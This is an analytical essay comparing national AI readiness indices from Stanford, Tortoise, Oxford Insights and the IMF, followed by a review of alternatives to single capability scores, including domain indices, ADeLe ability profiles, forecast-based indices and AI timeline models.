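With so few AI disasters on record, readers have to judge a risk index mainly by how its publisher built it. National AI indices can also be checked against each other, because several organisations rank the same countries. Two indices that measure the same thing should rank countries more similarly than two that measure different things. But this agreement is evidence only if it doesn't come from shared data, since two publishers who use the same table will agree even if the table is wrong.

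### Four indices and what they measure

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, Portulans Institute, September 2025) reviews nine indices. Some mainly measure AI development and adoption, some measure governance and rights, and some cover both. Four of the best known come from Stanford University, the media company Tortoise, the consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

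| | Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Tortoise's Global AI Index | Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index | IMF's AI Preparedness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | AI activity, development and impact in a country | Investment, innovation and implementation | How far a government can use AI to benefit the public | Conditions for adopting AI and adapting to it |
| Structure | 42 indicators, 8 pillars | 122 indicators, 3 pillars | 69 indicators, 6 pillars | 28 indicators, 4 dimensions |
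| Weights | Set by Stanford, but users can change them | Set by Tortoise | Equal until 2024, apparently unequal since | Equal across dimensions |
| Country size | Mostly totals, with a per-person version | Rankings by total and relative to size | A mix of totals and rates in the 2024 edition | Mostly rates and survey ratings |

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford weighted its index. Four senior team members each proposed a set of weights, and the index uses the median. Research and development gets 28.6%, the economy 22.9% and infrastructure 17.1%. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave each only 5.7%, because some countries lacked data on them. The weights therefore reflect judgments about both importance and data quality.

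Judging by the published weights, about three quarters of a country's score in Stanford HAI's index depends on totals and counts, such as papers, investment and supercomputers, and the rest depends on rates, ratios and yes-or-no questions. In the 2023 ranking, the United States comes first with 70.1 points, followed by China with 40.2 and the United Kingdom with 27.2. In the per-person version, Luxembourg comes first with 46.8, followed by Singapore with 43.7 and the United States with 27.3.

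Earlier editions of Oxford's index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The newest edition, for 2025, also covers how governments support AI in the wider economy and manage its harms (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). A plain average of its six pillars doesn't reproduce the ranking. Denmark averages 80.0 but ranks 11th, while Germany averages 78.6 and ranks 6th.

### How closely do they agree?

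Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, calculated the correlations between these four indices and the OECD's Going Digital index, which covers digital technology in general. The average correlation was 0.47, and it fell to 0.33 when he added two indices of AI governance. One of these, the Global Index on Responsible AI, has a correlation of −0.44 with Stanford's index.

The indices partly measure different things, so a low average correlation between them isn't necessarily a failure. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative: 0.93 between Oxford's index and the IMF's, 0.88 between Tortoise's and Stanford's, and only 0.32 between the IMF's and Stanford's.

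The 0.93 correlation raises a problem for Levy Yeyati's distinction between *readiness*, the capacity to adopt AI now, and *preparedness*, the capacity to adapt to the changes it brings. He warns that a country can have one without the other, but the leading indices of the two are more closely correlated than any other pair he highlights. Either the two capacities nearly always occur together, or the indices don't measure them separately.

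Shared data may account for some of this. UCLA's *Data Critique* lists the United Nations' telecommunications index and the World Economic Forum's survey of executives among the sources for Oxford's 2024 edition. The IMF uses UN figures on internet users, telephone lines and broadband, and takes six indicators from the World Economic Forum. The two indices' infrastructure scores have a correlation of 0.92.

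Income is another reason the indices correlate. Levy Yeyati finds that income per person, together with whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean, accounts for 39% of the variation in Oxford's scores and 43% in the IMF's. If the indices had nothing else in common, their correlation would be about $\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.43}$, or 0.41. The rest of the correlation must come from shared data or from real similarities between countries that income doesn't capture. His figures need some caution because one of his charts uses 364 entries from an index he says covers 183 countries.

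The 0.88 between Tortoise and Stanford may owe a lot to the United States. Levy Yeyati correlated scores, not ranks, so a country far ahead of the others has a large effect. Suppose 35 countries have unrelated scores on two indices, and one more country is $D$ standard deviations above their average on both. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{D^2}{36 + D^2}$$

With $D = 6$, this gives 0.5, even though the indices agree about nothing except the leader.

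The correlation between the IMF and Stanford indices is low partly because Stanford covers only 36 countries, most of them fairly rich. Their IMF scores are often close together, and this narrow range weakens the correlation. The United States, Estonia and the United Kingdom, for example, score 77, 76 and 73.

Similarly named components of different indices can also measure very different things. The correlation between Stanford's research score and the IMF's score for innovation and economic integration is 0.02. Stanford counts papers, citations, patents and AI models, while the IMF combines research spending as a share of the economy with measures such as tariffs and how freely foreigners can visit. Stanford's education score, which covers only AI degree programmes taught in English, also has a correlation of 0.02 with the IMF's score for human capital and labour policy.

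### Estonia, India and China

Levy Yeyati also compares ranks. The table adds Oxford's new edition to his figures, with the number of countries in each list in brackets.

| | Stanford (36) | Tortoise (83) | Oxford, old method (183) | Oxford, 2025 (195) | IMF (191) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 32 | 32 | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| India | 4 | 10 | 45 | 27 | 65 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 23 | 8 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
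| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Levy Yeyati measures disagreement by the gap between a country's best and worst ranks, but the lists have very different lengths. Estonia is 32nd on both Tortoise's list and Stanford's, which places it in the top 40% of the first but fifth from the bottom of the second.

Estonia does badly on Stanford's index mainly because a country of about 1.4 million people can't produce as many papers or attract as much investment as a large one. The IMF's measures, such as broadband subscriptions per 100 people, don't put small countries at a disadvantage. Oxford gives Estonia 99.6 out of 100 for public-sector adoption, the highest score of any country, but only 46.0 for development and diffusion, which includes the strength of its AI industry. Estonia also had less data available than Stanford normally requires, but Stanford included it for its strategic importance.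 Stanford fills gaps with the median of all the countries, which probably overstates Estonia's figures for measures that are national totals.

India, by contrast, benefits when an index counts totals. In Stanford's data, it ranks first for total citations of AI conference papers, second for AI projects on GitHub and third for journal papers. The IMF uses internet users per 100 people and average years of schooling, on which a large population is no advantage. Suppose a country of a billion people publishes 50,000 AI papers and one of five million publishes 2,000. The large country has 25 times as many papers, but the small one has eight times as many per person. A company looking for a large pool of researchers needs the total, while a government asking whether its citizens can benefit from AI needs a measure closer to the rate.

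China's rank depends more on what outsiders can observe. It rose from 23rd to 8th in Oxford's new edition, which Iida and colleagues attribute to growing evidence of its capabilities. But Oxford also changed the index's question, pillars and indicators, so how much China really improved is unclear. Iida and colleagues think 8th is still too low, because they have little access to data on how China uses AI. China scores 49.0 for public-sector adoption, compared with 92.9 for the United States. A plain average of the other five pillars would put China third, just behind the United Kingdom. The low adoption score may reflect less use of AI in government or less information about that use, because the index doesn't distinguish between them.

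Mistakes in the data can also move a country several places. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported in December that the Philippines had climbed seven places to 49th. Oxford replaced its report in January because some scores and rankings were wrong, and the correction moved the Philippines up another six places to 43rd. It also moved South Korea from 8th to 5th and China from 6th to 8th.

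### Points for having a strategy

Levy Yeyati's main complaint is that governments raise their index scores more through formal strategies and patents than by putting AI to use, which gives them a reason to "invest for the index". He says Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also reports anecdotal evidence that Latin American governments have published strategies in English to improve their scores, even when they had almost no money to carry them out.

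Stanford's index gives a country up to 4.4 points for having a national AI strategy, which it scores as yes or no. That is more than the 3.6 points for total private investment in AI or the 3.3 for patents, and about the same as the gap between France in 6th place and Singapore in 10th. If nearly every country has a strategy, the indicator barely separates those that do, but a country without one loses up to 4.4 points. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but left it out because the available surveys cover too few countries.

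Switzerland shows how much policy can matter in Oxford's index. It ranks 26th and Finland 18th, though their averages are almost the same on the five pillars other than policy capacity. That pillar covers a government's plans for AI, the resources behind them and its international cooperation. Switzerland scores 39 on it, compared with 100 for Egypt and 80.5 for Nigeria. Iida and colleagues acknowledge that many governments with a strategy still lack dedicated funding for it.

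The complaint is less convincing when applied to every index. Levy Yeyati cites Kenya's mobile money as the kind of innovation that indices rarely capture, but one of the IMF's indicators is the share of people who use mobile phones for online transactions. The IMF's indicators also don't include AI strategies. Oxford's new edition, which came out a month after his paper, has a pillar for public-sector adoption. Levy Yeyati had named Brazil and Uruguay as undervalued, but on this pillar Brazil scores 94.8, more than the United States, and Uruguay scores slightly higher than Germany.

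However, this pillar includes a government's ability to deliver online services, which isn't the same as using AI. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* offers a partial comparison. It finds consistently high performance in Estonia, France, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Oxford's pillar also scores Estonia and France highly, but gives the United Kingdom only 68.9, less than Hungary or Greece.

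### Levy Yeyati's two-part alternative

Levy Yeyati would replace the existing rankings with two tools. The first, the Composite Readiness–Preparedness Index, would sort the components of existing indices into six pillars: governance, innovation, infrastructure, skills, inclusion, and adoption. Where two components measured nearly the same thing, it would keep one and use the other as a check. It would then average the components within each pillar to give countries a common baseline.

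The other tool, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, would not rank countries. Every country would measure foundations such as electricity, internet access and digital skills, along with its capacity to learn and adjust its policies. It would then choose modules that match its goals. A country that wanted economic growth might track how many firms use AI and how their productivity changes, while one concerned about inclusion might track whether rural schools have access to AI tools. Governments, businesses and civil society would set the weights together. Levy Yeyati proposes a 12-month trial in Latin America, with results that would not be tied to development finance.

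Removing duplicates would reduce some of the overlap in data, but the baseline would still have most of the gaps in the indices it draws on. It would also produce rankings, so governments would still have a reason to try to raise their scores. The adaptive index avoids this by letting countries measure themselves against their own goals, but a government could choose modules on which it already does well. Regional institutions would provide technical help without scoring countries. Many of the proposed measures, such as the share of firms using AI, need surveys that many countries don't have.

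### The case for indices as diagnostic tools

Publishers present the indices as policy tools as well as rankings. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users change the weights to match their priorities and is meant to identify indicators that can guide policy. Fattorini and colleagues advise readers not to take ranks outside the top few too literally, because small changes in weights can reorder countries with close scores. Iida and colleagues want governments to use Oxford's index to find gaps, and accept that countries will take different routes. The OECD (2026) describes its new AI index as a way for governments to track how well they are carrying out its recommendations.

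This defence is reasonable because Nigeria's government can learn more from the gap between its scores for policy capacity (80.5) and AI infrastructure (39.1) than from its overall rank of 70th. Changing the weights also makes the value judgments visible, although users can't weight anything that Stanford doesn't measure.

But a diagnosis is useful only if fixing the reported weakness helps. Publishing a better strategy would raise Switzerland's score without necessarily helping Swiss hospitals or firms make better use of AI. Levy Yeyati compares the indices with each other and with income, but not with later adoption or productivity. Stanford's methods paper and Oxford's report don't test that relationship either.

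One way to run it would be to take an index from 2023 and fit

$$\text{AI use}_{2026} = a + b \times \text{AI use}_{2023} + c \times \log(\text{income}_{2023}) + d \times \text{index}_{2023} + \text{error}$$

across countries. The index would pass if $d$ were clearly positive, because it would then improve on a forecast from wealth and earlier AI use alone. The main obstacle is the lack of surveys that led Stanford to leave out business use of AI. An analyst could start with the countries that do have them, but if most of these are rich, their scores may be too similar for a reliable estimate.

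## What can be reported beside or instead of one score?

Levy Yeyati wants countries to choose measures that match their own goals. Publishers of AI capability indices now offer something similar, with separate scores for fields such as finance, law and mathematics. Other researchers have replaced the single score with a profile of abilities, a set of forecasts or a model of cause and effect. All of these approaches still use weights, but the weights apply to different things.

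### Scores for one field

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for six fields: finance and accounting, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering, and economics. The company lists common tasks in each field, using categories like those in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It weights each capability by how often it appears in those tasks. A 20-point lead on AutomationBench-AA, the test of workflows across business apps, adds 7 points to a model's score for strategy and operations but 1 point to its score for law.

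The finance weights have already changed. The earlier weights below come from Artificial Analysis' *能力指数の方法論*, an older Japanese version of the methodology page. The two models are invented.

| Capability | Earlier weight | Current weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step office work | 30% | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| Business knowledge | 30% | 25% | 60 | 50 |
| Reasoning | 20% | 15% | 60 | 50 |
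| Avoiding false answers | 5% | 15% | 40 | 80 |
| Using business apps | 10% | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Long documents | 5% | 5% | 30 | 30 |
| **Total, earlier weights** | | | **57.5** | **54.5** |
| **Total, current weights** | | | **55.5** | **57.5** |

Under the earlier weights, a model needed six extra points for avoiding false answers to make up for one point lost on knowledge, and now it needs fewer than two. Accountants' work can't have changed that much between the two versions, so the weights must also reflect the company's judgement. Frequency is an awkward basis for this weight because avoiding invented figures matters in every task an accountant does. Frequency also doesn't measure how serious a failure is.

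Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index* is less specialised than its name suggests. Only half of its weight is listed as coming from the business or finance portion of a test, and all five of its evaluations also appear in the general index. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 on the finance index and 58 on the general one, while GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on both, so a bank choosing between them would learn almost nothing new from the finance index. Artificial Analysis advises that individual benchmarks may be more informative for a specific use.

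Epoch AI's scores for mathematics and software engineering use the same scale as its general index. The method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability using only its results in one field. Two benchmarks are enough for a score, so one unusual result can change it a lot.

These scores can compare a model's maths with its general level, but they can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster at maths than at other things. Suppose every developer improves its models' maths, and models with a general score of 150 begin to pass maths tests that used to require 155. The next general fit will mostly lower the estimated difficulty of those tests, so the typical model's maths score will stay close to its general score. Epoch AI warns against using the scores for long-term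 trends for this reason, though a sudden jump by one family of models would still be visible.

### Profiles of abilities

A score for one profession still lets strengths offset weaknesses. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) keep them separate in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe, rates each task on 18 demands, each from 0 to 5 or more.

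| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Attention and search, understanding language, expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, everyday life |
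| Other sources of difficulty | How unusual the task is, how long it would take a competent person |

For example, a story that tests whether the reader can spot a character's false belief may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth value records how hard the answer is to guess.

To build a profile, Zhou and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Write a rubric for each demand, with example tasks at every level.
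2. Have GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.
3. Run the model on the questions and plot its success rate at each level of a demand, leaving out questions on which another demand is higher.
4. Take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability.

Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences by this method. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

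A model's ADeLe ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike its ECI score. The ADeLe Team point out that factor analysis can find an ability only if the models differ on it, so it misses any ability that all current models have or all lack. The four-axis extension of the ECI infers its abilities from the scores, while ADeLe defines them in advance. However, the researchers have to choose the list, and some of their choices overlap. Ratings on two pairs of demands have correlations above 0.8.

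Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile predicts failure because the model's second ability is too low, however strong the third is. To make actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical classifier for each model on the task ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. The classifier can therefore learn how far one ability makes up for another.

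The team measures accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a task the model got right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

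The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is the most encouraging result, since a buyer's tasks will also be unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues found that predictors based on the text of the questions did about as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones. However, the unfamiliar tasks were still benchmark questions, so the results don't show how well ADeLe would predict success at a job that takes a week.

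The ratings are useful even before anyone runs a model. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities that the makers claimed to test with those that the questions required in a suitable range. At most 40% of the abilities on either list were on both, and for nine benchmarks the lists did not overlap.

The published profiles cover only text tasks and older models, and the team is asking others to help build newer versions. Measuring stronger models also requires harder questions. If a model passes most questions at level 5, its ability, meaning the level at which it would fail half the time, lies beyond nearly all the data and has to be extrapolated.

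### Indices made of forecasts

Some readers care about things that no benchmark covers, such as whether governments will be ready for much more capable AI. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure such things with forecasts. They broke three scenarios for 2025 into predictors, such as rising tension between the United States and China, and chose measurable quantities to stand for each predictor. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast those quantities.

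The index counts surprises relative to past trends:

$$\text{trend departure} = \frac{\text{crowd forecast} - \text{projection from past data}}{\text{width of the projection's 95\% interval}}$$

For trade between the two countries in 2021, the crowd's forecast was 142 billion dollars below the projection, and the interval was 156 billion wide. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a departure of 0.9 towards less trade. The departures for the other three measures of tension were 1.1 for Chinese visas, 0.5 for American opinion of China and 0 for Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The unweighted average of all four is 0.6. Page and colleagues note that giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would raise the average to 0.8.

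They didn't combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. Their figures show how bad such a score could have been. The next table counts a predictor as positive if it points towards a scenario and negative if it points away.

| Predictor | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
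|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tension | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Military AI research | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial AI research | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Skilled migration | +0.3 | −0.3 | not used |
| Remote tech work | −5.2 | +5.2 | not used |
| Plain average | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

Page and colleagues read the forecasts as evidence against the Virtually Integrated scenario, in which tensions ease and the AI industry booms. A plain average would have ranked that scenario first, entirely because of remote work. The forecasts date from 2020, when the pandemic had made earlier trends in remote work a poor guide.

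The crowd's forecasts had some value in themselves. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* compared them with projections from historical data, but some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so the forecasters may have seen some of the data.

The forecasting platform Metaculus combines several questions into one number. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes how it built an index of readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants at a workshop in November 2024 imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030, and each proposed three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before its arrival. They discussed the questions and narrowed them to eight, then each distributed ten points among those eight. A question about laws requiring safety commitments and outside audits tied for first place with one about a public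 list of AI incidents.

Forecasters then estimate the chance that each answer will be yes. The index runs from −100 to 100, and this formula matches Hickman's description:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of yes, and the weight $w_i$ is negative if a yes would be bad news. Suppose an audit law has a weight of 4 and a 60% chance, an incident list has a weight of 4 and a 70% chance, and the theft of a leading model has a weight of −2 and an 80% chance. The index is then 12.

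A weighted average gives the right expected value for the index however the questions are related. But it hides those relationships, which can decide whether the world is ready. Take two laws with equal weights and a 50% chance each:

| Relationship between the laws | Both pass | One passes | Neither passes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Pass or fail together | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
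| Legislators have time for only one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

If the laws work only in combination, the chance of being ready is 25%, 50% or zero, depending on how the questions are correlated, even though the index is the same. The workshop's participants debated how correlated the questions were because they wanted questions that complemented each other, but the formula doesn't account for correlation.

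The arrival of AGI may affect the answers too. The workshop assumed that AGI arrives in 2030, but the treaty question on Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* covers what happens before 2 January 2030, whether or not AGI has arrived. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving on time, and an audit law has an 80% chance of passing if it does and 30% if it doesn't. Forecasters should then give the law 40%, which is equivalent to an index value of −20. If they assumed that AGI would arrive on time, they would give it 80%, which is equivalent to +60.

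Metaculus could ask forecasters for these conditional probabilities, but Hickman wanted a quicker process. She says that the weights may even be "vibes-based".

### Models of what drives what

An explicit model is meant to represent the dependence that an average leaves out. The AI Futures Project uses one, with three different starting points, to forecast when AI will automate coding.

| Starting point | What the forecaster has to assume | Main difficulty |
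|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Which task length corresponds to automated coding, and how fast the trend will accelerate | Perhaps no finite length is enough |
| Coding speed-up | How much AI speeds up programmers now, how fast that is growing, and how high it must go | The current figure is hard to measure |
| Revenue | How revenue rises with capability, and how much the leading company will be earning at the milestone | Revenue has many other causes |

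The speed-up method is the group's favourite, and a simple version takes one line. If AI makes programmers $u$ times as fast, the method assumes that $u - 1$ doubles at a steady rate:

$$\text{months left} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{u_{\text{needed}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that $u$ was 2, that $u - 1$ doubled every five months, and that automated coding would require a 20-fold speed-up. The first row uses his estimates, and the other rows replace some of them with other figures he considered.

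| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | 25 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | 15 |
| 4× | 3.5 months | 20× | 9 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | 44 |

The speed-up estimate of 4 comes from Anthropic's survey of its own staff, and 1.04 is the lowest estimate from a METR study that probably understated the effect. The date depends much more on the current speed-up than on the exact finishing line. A capability index alone wouldn't show people who disagree about the date that the speed-up is the measurement to argue about.

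The group's full model adds feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its final forecast is a weighted mixture of the three methods, so it relies on weights, as a composite index does. But these weights apply to rival forecasts of the same event, so it will eventually be possible to check which forecast was closest. A composite index's weights can't be checked this way, because no event can settle how many points of business knowledge a point of honesty is worth.

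Making the assumptions explicit also reveals indicators that don't drive outcomes. The group compares real events with *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario, and estimates that they are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. One of the measures was public awareness of AI. A reply on the group's behalf, in the discussion below *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), accepted that awareness doesn't affect how fast AI capabilities improve, so perhaps it shouldn't have counted towards forecasts of timing. Removing it would have made the predicted dates earlier.

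The model still relies on single scores, though. It summarises capability as "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software) and converts this directly into ECI points. The group admits that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is increasingly doubtful. Its forecasts also change a lot. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

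### The case for keeping one score

Someone who picks one model from a dashboard of separate results still chooses how to weight them. Suppose one model scores 60 for coding and 50 for writing, and another scores 50 and 70. If a manager picks the first model using a weighted sum of the scores, coding must have more than two thirds of the weight. The manager may not notice this, and colleagues can't object to the weight if nobody has written it down.

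A published score fixes the weights before the results come in. With a dashboard, a developer can advertise whichever row looks best, and a commentator can find a row to support almost any story. Hickman welcomes the disagreement that stated weights provoke, writing that "it would be a sorry index that received no push-back".

This is a good argument for stating weights, but not for having only one set. A hospital and a software firm should weight the same results differently, and a single score makes it easy for both to use the publisher's weights without choosing their own. A publisher can offer a default score with its components and let readers change the weights. Epoch AI already lets users design their own version of the ECI.

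### Matching the format to the decision

One score on a common scale is hard to replace for tracking a trend over several years. The ECI suits this better than an average whose tests keep changing, and much better than Epoch AI's scores for single fields. ADeLe's fixed levels could track each ability separately, if researchers keep adding harder questions and keep the levels consistent when the rater changes.

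A buyer choosing a model can use a profession index to draw up a shortlist, then set minimum requirements for what is essential to the work. For finance, that might be a limit on false answers. A large buyer could also use ADeLe's rubrics to rate the demands of its own tasks and check which models' abilities meet them. Finally, the buyer should try the models on real work and measure the costs and staff time.

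Rules need a separate limit for each area, because danger in one area should trigger a response however weak the model is elsewhere. Suppose a rule applies when the average of a model's hacking and biology scores passes 60. A model that scores 90 for hacking and 20 for biology averages 55, so the rule wouldn't apply, but a separate limit on hacking would cover it. The general ECI would be a particularly poor trigger for a rule on hacking, because its benchmarks include almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to calculate a cyber score.

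Setting separate limits increases the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, 23% of safe models would be flagged by at least one. A regulator could reduce this by repeating a test before acting. The limit also shouldn't be the level at which a model succeeds half the time, as in ADeLe or METR's time horizon, because an attacker who can retry freely doesn't need a success rate that high. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success.

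Forecasts are better suited to triggering a review than a restriction. Page and colleagues proposed their index partly to warn policymakers when to reconsider a strategy. They also warned that forecasters might manipulate the results to get the policy they want, and a rule with automatic consequences would give forecasters more reason to do so.
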